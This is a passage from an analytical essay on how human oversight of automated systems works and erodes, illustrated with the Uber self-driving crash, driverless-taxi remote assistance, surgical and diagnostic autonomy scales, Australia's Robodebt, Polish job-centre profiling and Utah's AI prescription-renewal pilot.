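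The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
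| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, can no longer steer around her, and holds back braking for one second without an alert | Looks up at about this time |
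| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software had detected the woman early enough but never identified that she was crossing the road. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history of movement. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians while the system was driving, so the company was relying on them to handle a common event as well as rare malfunctions.

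Uber held back braking for one second because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. That second was meant to let the system check the hazard or the operator take over. This is the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as in the take-off example, and Uber reduced false alarms by leaving more of the misses to the operator. But the system didn't signal to the operator that the second had begun. When the alert sounded, the car was about 12 feet from the woman.

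A rough calculation suggests that braking a second earlier would only have slowed the car to about 30 mph by the time it reached the woman, because Uber had limited how hard and how suddenly the software could brake. The software lost more time in the four seconds before that second, when it was tracking her without predicting her path.

An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimates that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond, with a clear view under streetlights. But a television show was streaming on the operator's phone, and the operator looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, which had little to check its screen against, this operator only had to look at the road. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash.

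It also found that Uber had contributed by removing other safeguards:

- **The second operator.** Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people. Uber went down to one after a tablet made it easier to record events, which allowed the company to put more cars on the road.
- **Volvo's emergency braking.** Uber switched it off while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.
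- **Checks on operators.** Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissing nine and retraining the rest.

The 18 cases should have worried Uber, particularly since it mostly checked recordings after somebody reported a possible violation. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times with the system driving. A long record of uneventful trips makes it harder for an operator to keep watching, and the NTSB called this operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

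After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alert both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's braking system on and stopped suppressing its own. In Uber's simulation, the revised software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber's engineers knew about this crash when they revised the software, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle a situation they hadn't anticipated.

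The NTSB describes the car's system as intended for level 4, at which nobody needs to supervise, but the operator in Tempe had the duties of a level 2 driver. Under J3016, a test car has the level of the product its manufacturer intends to build, and it is incorrect to call the car level 2 merely because a test driver has to supervise it. That rule makes sense for classifying designs, but it means that a test car's level doesn't show how much depends on the operator. Anyone assessing the risk to pedestrians would have needed to know the operator's duties more than Uber's plans for the product.

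### Remote assistance in driverless taxis

As of 2026, taxis carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, though people in an office may still help the cars. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists terms for this kind of support among the main additions to the 2021 edition of the levels.

J3016 distinguishes a remote driver, who steers or brakes in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives information or advice while the car does the driving. In one example, a taxi stops because something in its lane looks too big to drive over. An assistant looks through the taxi's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the taxi to proceed.

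The taxi is at level 4 throughout, but the human assistant has the approval role for this one decision because the taxi doesn't continue until they say yes. If the assistant is mistaken about the bag, the taxi may drive over whatever it really is. If the assistant does nothing, the taxi stays where it is, which is usually safer than continuing but could block an ambulance.

The level doesn't indicate how often a taxi needs such help, how many taxis share one assistant, or how long a taxi waits for an answer. Suppose each of 1,000 taxis asks one question an hour and each question takes two minutes to answer. On average 33 assistants are busy, so a staff of 50 can easily keep up. But if all 1,000 taxis ask at the same moment, the last one waits about 40 minutes.

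In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo said its cars could handle dark signals but sometimes asked staff for confirmation. The sudden rise in requests created a backlog, and some delayed cars added to the congestion. Although each car was designed to operate without a driver, the fleet still depended on how quickly staff could answer.

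A small difference in what a remote person does can also change a feature's level. A feature that sometimes needs a remote person to take over the driving is at level 3, but one that needs the person to draw a new path around roadworks can be at level 4. The distinction matters if the connection fails, because a car that steers itself can still stop safely. A bad decision by the remote person could send either car to the wrong place, so the distinction matters less in that case.

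### Surgical robots

In 2017 Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots in an editorial in *Science Robotics*. The levels have the same numbers as those for driving, but the human often has a different job at the same level.

| Level | Surgical robot | Driving system with the same number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows the surgeon's commands | The driver does everything |
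| 1 | Guides or assists while the surgeon keeps continuous control | Handles steering or speed while the driver does the rest |
| 2 | Performs a task the surgeon has started, such as a row of stitches, while the surgeon monitors | Handles steering and speed while the driver monitors |
| 3 | Proposes a plan, which it carries out once the surgeon has chosen or approved it | Drives, and asks a person to take over when necessary |
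| 4 | Makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | Drives without supervision under limited conditions |
| 5 | Performs an entire operation without a human | Drives without supervision wherever a typical driver could |

The driving and surgical scales agree reasonably well up to level 2. Both call level 3 "conditional", but the surgeon mainly contributes before the robot acts, while the driver mainly contributes after something has gone wrong. The difference at level 4 could be dangerous, because a hospital manager who knew the driving levels might conclude that a level 4 surgical robot needs no supervision, although the surgical definition requires it.

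Most robots in use are far below that level. Reviewers who rated the 49 surgical robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2015 and 2023 put 42 of them at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. Their scale is similar to Yang's but starts at 1, so the lowest categories don't mean quite the same thing. The count is a fair summary of how little independence these robots have, but it doesn't measure how safe they are or how often surgeons use the more autonomous functions.

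In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that their robot SRT-H had carried out one phase of gallbladder removal in the laboratory without human help. It clipped and cut the duct and artery, a sequence of 17 tasks, and succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders tested. The robot chose its next step and corrected its own errors, which suggests a higher level than the stitching example. But the organs were outside the body, so the robot did not have to deal with breathing or heavy bleeding, and it did not have to decide whether anyone needed surgery.

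An engineer working on automated driving would describe such a test by its level and its operating conditions. Yang's scale has no separate category for conditions, so two robots could share a level even if one worked only on organs in a laboratory and the other on patients in an emergency.

### Software that diagnoses

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the billing codes that US doctors use. It sorts medical software by what the software does for the doctor:

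- **Assistive** software detects something relevant, such as a spot on a scan, without analysing it.
- **Augmentative** software analyses or measures the data, but a doctor still interprets the result.
- **Autonomous** software interprets the data and reaches a clinical conclusion without a doctor taking part at the time.

The autonomous class has three sublevels:

| Sublevel | What the software does | What the doctor must do | Closest human role |
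|---|---|---|---|
| I | Offers a diagnosis or treatment options | Act before anything happens | Approval |
| II | Starts a diagnosis or treatment option, with an alert and a chance to override it | Override it if necessary, though some options still need the doctor's action | Veto |
| III | Starts treatment | Take the initiative to contest it | Monitoring or later review |

Little in these sublevels comes from the driving scale, and they are more useful for knowing what happens if the doctor does nothing. In that case, the patient waits at sublevel I, while treatment begins at sublevel III. Sublevel II is less clear because it covers some options that proceed on their own and others that still need someone to act. It also sets no minimum time for an override.

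IDx-DR, an eye-screening system now sold as LumineticsCore, belongs in the autonomous class. The FDA authorised it in 2018 to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months, and no specialist has to look at the photographs first.

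A referral is closest to sublevel I, since somebody has to arrange it and the specialist decides on any treatment. A negative result is harder to place, because there is no treatment to approve and in practice the patient goes home.

In the trial that supported its authorisation, the system found about 87% of patients who had the disease and correctly cleared about 91% of those who didn't. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the system refers 174 of them and misses 26. It also refers 72 healthy patients, whose results the specialist can correct. The 26 missed patients never reach the specialist, so no human corrects those errors unless symptoms appear or the next screening finds the disease. A clinic could truthfully say that a specialist examines every patient before treatment, even though that examination can catch only mistaken referrals.

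The system could still be well worth using, because many people with diabetes miss their eye examinations, and patients who aren't screened have no chance of an early diagnosis. Its value depends on how it compares with the care these patients would otherwise get, and the AMA's classes don't measure that.

### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

Driving is one continuous task, and the person who takes over sits in the same car, sees the same road and has the same controls, so it makes sense to ask who the fallback is. In the eye-screening example, a family doctor orders the test, a nurse takes the photographs, the software interprets them, a clerk books the appointment and a specialist treats the patient. If the software fails, the nurse can't take over. Somebody has to notice the failure before the clinic can send the photographs to a specialist, whose answer may take days.

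Medical care also has no general equivalent of a car pulling over. A screening program that can't read a photograph can safely refer the patient, but a robot that stops halfway through cutting an artery leaves the patient in danger, so a surgeon has to be ready to continue. For some operations, a robot may therefore need a human who is more available than a level 4 car's passenger, however rarely the robot fails.

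J3016 also leaves the user to decide whether and where to travel, even at level 5, whereas the upper levels of Yang and colleagues' scale cover medical decisions as well as the physical work of surgery. Combining the two makes it hard to rank a robot that stitches perfectly but can't judge whether to operate against a program that makes good treatment decisions but can't perform surgery. The four-stage model would rate choosing an action and carrying it out separately.

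The analogy with driving works best for a single physical task. A surgeon watching a robot make a row of stitches can see the tissue and take over within seconds, much as a driver can take over from a car. The analogy weakens as the scale extends to all of a patient's care, where a different person may be responsible for each step.

The scales for ships and trains take account of where the crew or staff are. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, has used four degrees of autonomy, from automated processes with a crew aboard to a fully autonomous ship. The two middle degrees are both for remotely controlled ships, one with a crew aboard and the other without. A driverless taxi, by contrast, is at level 4 with or without remote assistants. Urban railways use grades of automation. At grade 2 the train drives itself between stations while a driver starts it and deals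 with emergencies, at grade 3 an attendant travels on board, and at grade 4 the train needs no staff on board. Because a railway can fence off its tracks, the grades can focus on staffing and include little about traffic.

### The case for a common scale

Defenders of the driving levels can reply that regulators, insurers and buyers need a shared vocabulary, even an imperfect one. SAE International's stated aims for the levels are to clarify the driver's role, help lawmakers define the scope of their rules, support technical specifications and save time in communication. The retrospective *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) describes how the scale first gave engineers common terms and later expanded to include more of the human roles in automated driving.

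Whether a car was at level 2 or level 3 determines who was supposed to be watching the road, so an insurer investigating a motorway crash has good reason to ask. Lawmakers can use the same boundary, and some US states have roughly done so by applying the term "autonomous" to systems at level 3 or above. For a buyer, the level is more informative than a brand name like Autopilot or ProPilot, which the NTSB thinks can add to public confusion. The NTSB also doubts that the public finds the levels easy to relate to, so a dealer would still need to explain that "level 2" means "keep watching the road".

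A car's level doesn't show whether it is safe. J3016 sets no performance requirements, so buyers and regulators have to rely largely on the manufacturer's knowledge of its own design. Insurers also can't use the level to decide who is liable, because SAE International describes the roles it defines as technical, not legal. Under its definitions, a level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts as ready to take over.

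The reply is weaker for Yang's scale, because a hospital that buys a level 3 robot learns that a surgeon must choose or approve a plan, but not how long the surgeon must then stay in the room. The AMA's classes serve their narrower purpose better. They help a payer distinguish software that supports a doctor's interpretation from software that makes the interpretation itself, which affects whose work the bill should cover. A hospital could use J3016's questions without its numbers, and ask of each task who does it, who watches, who takes over and under what conditions. It would find that a specialist watches the eye-screening system's referrals but nobody watches the patients sent home.

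## How decision support becomes the decision: Robodebt and two scoring systems

Who decides, who watches and who takes over can all change after an organisation starts using a system. In automation creep, a decision aid gradually becomes the actual decision maker, without an explicit choice to automate the decision. This can happen when an organisation removes the human steps around the aid, as Australia's government did in the welfare scheme known as Robodebt. It can also happen while every human step stays in place. Clerks in Polish job centres could overrule the category a computer assigned to an unemployed person, but they rarely did.

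### From a lead to a debt

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, had for years compared the income people declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. To investigate mismatches, DHS selected about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the mismatch, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records, and only then might DHS raise a debt. This account comes from the overview of a royal commission (a formal public inquiry), reproduced at length in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

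In 2015 the government adopted a new process for 866,857 possible overpayments from three earlier years. It worked like this:

1. The computer compared the two income records and found a mismatch.
2. DHS wrote to the recipient, who had to go online and explain it.
3. If the recipient didn't respond, didn't explain the mismatch or agreed with the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given.
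4. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid in a fortnight, the system treated the difference as a debt, and DHS could add a 10% penalty.

In terms of the four-stage model, software that had supplied information now also analysed it and selected the outcome. If nobody acted, the result was now a debt, whereas previously an officer had to establish one. The recipient could in effect veto the debt by disproving it, but this could require payslips from five years earlier, and DHS's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

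### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose a woman is out of work from July to December, declares no earnings, and receives $500 a fortnight in benefits. In January she starts a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. By the end of June, when the Australian financial year ends, she has earned $26,000 over 13 fortnights and owes the government nothing.

Her employer reports $26,000 for the whole financial year, without the date on which she started. Under simplified benefit rules, a recipient can earn $150 a fortnight without penalty and then loses 50 cents of benefit for every further dollar. The calculation is then:

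| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Average income: $26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights | $1,000 a fortnight |
| Supposed overpayment: ($1,000 − $150) × 0.5 | $425 a fortnight |
| Debt for the 13 fortnights on benefit | $5,525 |
| Debt with the 10% penalty | $6,077.50 |

If the employer had given January as her starting date, the same arithmetic would have produced no debt. Logging on might not help her, because if she correctly confirmed that she had earned $26,000 that year, the system would still average the figure. The royal commission found that people who did this had no warning of how DHS would use their answer.

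Averaging can also miss real overpayments. Someone who earned $300 every other fortnight without declaring it would be overpaid $75 each time, but their average of $150 a fortnight would show no overpayment. According to an expert report for the commission, summarised in The Conversation, averaging suits people with steady earnings all year and is especially unreliable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

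### Twenty thousand letters a week

DHS had tried the process on a small scale in 2015, and only about 40% of people made contact. At that rate, 12,000 of every 20,000 letters would lead to averaging because nobody answered. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. DHS also left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online.

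In September 2016 DHS went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week, roughly the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online process.

The royal commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Removing it did increase the scale of the harm, since officers working at the old pace could not have raised so many false debts. But the rule was faulty before the online system existed. In a manual version in 2015, staff handled the cases but still relied on the employer's total if the recipient didn't respond. An officer who had to follow that rule would have reached the same wrong answer about the woman in the example. Restoring the human step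 would have helped her only if the officer had also gone back to asking employers for detailed records.

Officers had previously concentrated on the cases most likely to involve overpayment, and the commission thought those reviews had probably already found most of the overpaid money. The new process added hundreds of thousands of less likely cases, so even a more accurate method would probably have produced a larger share of false alarms than before.

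By January 2017 newspapers had reported many demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide. Ministers maintained that the system had not changed. DHS revised the process but kept averaging, and most of the people it targeted came later. The Australian Government's response to the commission cites 681,292 reviews under the next version alone.

### What has followed

The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced all debts that relied on averaging to zero. It had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each (InDaily Queensland, *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink*, 2023). The original measure was supposed to save $1.7 billion over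 five years, but the scheme cost the government A$565 million (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023).

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear way to seek review. It also recommended publishing rules and algorithms so that outside experts can examine them, and giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. The government accepted these recommendations at least in principle, but was still consulting on the law in January 2025 (Human Technology Institute, 2025). In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper reasons such schemes arise.

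The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people. Its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in corrupt conduct. One, a DHS manager, intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, while they were preparing the cabinet proposal. The NACC cleared the other four people, according to Information Age.

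These findings suggest that "creep" only partly describes Robodebt. The government deliberately automated the process because the predicted savings depended on it, but nobody openly chose to treat an average as proof of a debt. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. Ministers could therefore approve "automation" without learning that an average, previously only a lead to investigate, would be treated as a debt.

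### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. People in profile II had the widest choice, including training and subsidised jobs, while those in profile III could get very little. The software used 24 items of information, such as age, education and the main obstacle to finding work. It gave each answer between 0 and 8 points, combined the points with a formula and recommended a profile.

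The designers meant this as advice, and the clerk made the final decision. This was around level 4 on the ten-level scale. But clerks had to give a reason only if they changed the recommendation. They changed fewer than 4% of the profiles, even though many of them were critical of the tool. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) investigates why.

A low rate of changes doesn't by itself show that oversight has failed. If the software were wrong in 3% of cases and clerks caught every error, they would change 3% of the profiles. That explanation is unlikely here. In an official evaluation, 44% of staff called the tool useless for their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). The ministry had also not designed the formula to predict a person's chances of finding a job. Its internal documents show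 that it adjusted the formula to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that the actual shares were 2% in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

Under the law, help was supposed to suit each person's needs, but the profiles the software assigned partly reflected how the ministry wanted to divide people up. So a clerk could see that a woman needed training but have no way to tell whether her profile was a mistake or intended.

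The 4% figure also misses some of the clerks' influence. Clerks entered many of the answers themselves, and some adjusted them to get the profile that the unemployed person wanted. The records would show such a case as agreement with the computer. These clerks made their decision when they entered the answers, but in a count of overrides they would look the same as clerks who let the computer decide.

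Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute the reluctance to override partly to policy and to how job centres organised the work, not just to the clerks' attitudes. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same software, adds professional and technological factors. It contrasts this with earlier research, which focused on cognitive limits such as over-reliance on machines. Training on automation bias would therefore address only part of the problem.

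Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government abandoned it in 2019. The ruling was largely about where the law specified which personal data the software could use, so it didn't settle whether clerks were really making the decisions.

### SCHUFA and the lender

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and supplies these scores to lenders. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of their score. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

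In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to make a contract. Baum and Laux mention the case in a footnote and treat the legal meaning of "decision" as separate from their question of who is causally necessary. A loan officer who must sign every refusal is in the loop by their definition, but under the court's ruling the relevant decision could already have been made when another company's computer produced the score.

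The same score can therefore be a decision at one lender and only evidence at another. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications with a score below 600. The first refuses 980, while the second also considers income and savings and refuses 600. The first bank appears to draw strongly on the score, and the second much less so, although SCHUFA did the same work for both.

Even 980 refusals out of 1,000 don't prove that the first bank's officers were relying on the score, because they might have examined each file carefully and found that nearly all of these applicants were poor risks. The bank could check with a stricter version of the test for the plumber's loan, by giving officers the same files with different scores. If their decisions changed with the score, they were relying on it.

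The ruling also affects who can explain a refusal. The bank knows the score but may not know how SCHUFA calculated it, so if only the bank had a duty to explain the refusal, the applicant could be left without an explanation. But SCHUFA's legal position depends on how each bank uses the score, which SCHUFA can't easily observe.

### Why the human step loses its effect

Heavy caseloads are the simplest explanation of how decision support becomes the decision. A benefits official with 40 refusals to check in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, which may be enough to open the evidence and notice a severance payment. With 300 refusals, the official has the same powers but only about a minute and a half per case, which is too little time to use them. Robodebt's savings target had a similar effect across the whole scheme, because human reviews would have used up much of the predicted saving.

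Defaults matter most when people are busy or absent. Under Robodebt, people who did not respond were given a debt. In the Polish software, the recommended profile stood unless the clerk changed it, and clerks had to give a reason only if they made a change. If agreeing takes one minute and disagreeing takes ten, a clerk who overrules the computer in ten cases a day needs an extra hour and a half. Disagreement is also easier to trace to a particular person, so a clerk who is unsure may feel safer agreeing. An agency could reduce this bias toward agreement by asking for a short reason in a random sample of all decisions, including agreements.

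Staff may also lose the ability to disagree with the system. If Bainbridge's argument about plant operators also applies to officials, those who stop investigating cases will become worse at it, and new officials may never learn how. This is plausible, but neither the Robodebt findings nor the Polish evidence shows that it happened. The EDPS warns more generally against assuming that human supervisors have the authority to decide or a suitable way to override the system.

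Managers can then cite the low number of overrides as a reason to remove the human. Suppose a program is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases and hurried officials catch 100 of the errors. The override rate is 1%, so a manager might conclude that the program is 99% accurate, when it is 95% accurate. If the manager then drops the approval step, all 500 errors get through instead of 400. A blind check of a sample of cases would give a more accurate estimate.

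### Planned moves from "in" to "on"

Reducing human approval can be a deliberate choice rather than creep. Many practitioners plan to move people from "in" to "on" the loop as they gain confidence in a system, and there is a good case for this once they have shown that the system is reliable. If a benefits office has shown that its program almost never makes a mistake when it grants simple claims, officials can stop approving those grants and spend longer on refusals. Claimants get their money sooner, and the office can still check a sample of the grants.

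Evidence that a system works has to cover the job it will do next. A consultant interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* described engineers who gave a $5 million underwater vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. It went off course after its third obstacle and had to be stopped by its emergency cut-off. The consultant blamed the skipped tests, not the added autonomy. The vehicle was in a controlled environment and had a working cut-off, but the people who received Robodebt letters had neither protection.

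Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval, all before the program starts. These requirements are demanding for a minor change to a form, but reasonable for a program that can take away someone's income. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* also argues for continuously assessing whether human control is effective, which matters because caseloads and staff change after launch.

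Several signs help to distinguish a deliberate step from creep:

| What to look for | Deliberate step | Creep |
|---|---|---|
| The choice | Someone with authority recorded what the computer would now decide | Practice changed, or the record describes only a "faster process" |
| Evidence | Independent checks on the same kind of case | Few overrides, or good results on easier cases |
| Scope | Specified cases, with a new review before adding others | The same rule spreads to new groups or years |
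| Disagreement | People have the time and authority to disagree | Only disagreement takes effort or needs a reason |
| Public description | Matches what happens in practice | Still says that a human decides, or that nothing has changed |
| A way back | Trained staff can take over if the results are bad | Nobody has kept the skills or the time |

No single sign is enough to judge a scheme. Robodebt had cabinet approval, so it would look deliberate to anyone who checked only for a signature. But the approved proposal left out averaging, DHS expanded the scheme without properly evaluating its pilot, and the public description was false. The Polish scheme was backed by law and gave a clerk real authority, so its weaknesses would appear mainly in the rows on evidence and disagreement.

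According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), a program now calculates Australian aged care support packages, and the human assessor who enters the information cannot override the result. If so, the assessor only supplies data and is not the decision maker. Someone who needs more care than the program allows would have to find another official with the power to change the result.

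## Prior approval and retrospective review: automated prescription renewals in Utah

A Utah contract sets out a planned move from human approval of automated prescription renewals to later human review. In October 2025 the state allowed Doctronic, which runs an AI chatbot for health questions, to use AI to renew prescriptions, a job that state law reserves for licensed professionals. At first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Later, physicians are to review renewals only after the AI has issued them, and eventually they are to review only a sample.

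### What the agreement covers

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is still titled a draft, but all the parties have signed it. It lists 192 medicines, from vitamin C and ibuprofen to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI may renew a listed medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed it, but may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

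Patients first prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or its label. Doctronic then checks Surescripts, a network that records which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. The chatbot asks whether the medicine is working, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If the renewal seems appropriate, the AI approves it. It refers the case to a physician if the records conflict, the case falls outside medical guidelines or the answers suggest a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

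The physicians' review changes in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal | Approval |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Retrospective review |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases each quarter | Retrospective review of a sample |

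The 250 patients are the total for the whole pilot, across all nine drug classes on the list, so an even spread would give about 28 patients per class. The agreement lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for moving to the next phase.

A pharmacist still has to dispense the medicine in phases 2 and 3, which gives a person another chance to stop a bad renewal. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the argument that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and the AI cannot. But the agreement only authorizes pharmacists to question a renewal and does not require them to reassess the patient.

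### Who is liable

The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for monitoring and operating its system, and patients keep their right to sue. The state promises not to take action against the company for renewing prescriptions without a licence. It also promises not to discipline a physician who relies on the AI and whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. So in phase 3, a physician's name on a prescription would not mean that a physician had looked at the case.

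In its terms of service, Doctronic denied that it could be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists updated terms among the changes to the pilot.

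Courts have not yet decided whether Doctronic has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, as the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello points out in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). The company says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. Insurance may help pay a claim, but a patient would still have to establish who was at fault.

### Objections from physicians

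The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. Eleven of its 14 members called in April for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical decision, because patients can otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that blood thinners, for example, can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer after the original prescription (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

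The state declined to suspend the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) gives the reason that a physician was still approving every renewal. That is a good answer during phase 1, but it won't hold in phase 2, when the board's objection matters more.

In the May memo, officials accepted part of the criticism. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has received, but not a recent blood test or a new diagnosis of kidney disease. Officials conceded that such gaps matter most in chronic illness, which the pilot treats, but still decided against requiring access to a patient's full medical record. About 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and pharmacists in the state can already give a 30-day emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. Doctronic would instead have to recommend that patients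 share their record or have a free video appointment, and ask those who declined why.

The memo also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list and adding checks for blood thinners, steroids and the diuretic chlorthalidone. Officials defended the list partly by saying that it excluded medicines needing routine laboratory tests, yet they wanted a blood test on file for anyone renewing chlorthalidone. The original list was evidently less cautious than they had thought. Perrone reported that a drug for irregular heartbeats had come off the list by July.

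### Early results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. The AI referred the remaining 28% to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

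A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So of every 100, the first physician accepted 91, the second accepted another six, and neither accepted the remaining three.

This procedure could only raise the figure, because the second physician saw only the renewals the first had questioned. According to the state's slides, the reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. If a second physician had also checked the 91 accepted renewals and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have accepted only about 83 of the 100. A physician's disagreement doesn't prove the AI was wrong, but 97% is a generous measure of how often it was right.

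The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient doesn't mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the physician can agree and both be wrong. The American College of Physicians (2026) therefore argues that agreement rates alone can't establish that the AI is safe to use without prior review, and wants independent studies of whether the AI misses clinically significant problems. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

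After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate. But physicians had approved every renewal, so the lack of reported serious incidents is evidence about the AI and its reviewers together.

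Seven months in, the pilot was still in phase 1. Earlier that month, Utah's programme covered four companies, and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). One of the companies, Nolla Health, can use AI to write first-time prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The pilot agreement's first term ran until 24 October 2026 and could be extended once, by up to a year. All of Doctronic's published results come from the approval phase, so they don't yet show how well retrospective review works.

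### What 250 clean cases could prove

Suppose physicians had found no errors in 250 cases during phase 1. If a fraction $e$ of the AI's renewals are wrong, the chance that 250 random cases contain no errors is $(1-e)^{250}$, which falls to 5% when $e$ is about 1.2%. So even then, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. At 100,000 renewals a year, that would be about 1,200 errors.

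Rare errors are even harder to find, because an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases has a 22% chance ($1 - 0.999^{250}$) of appearing at least once in the first 250.

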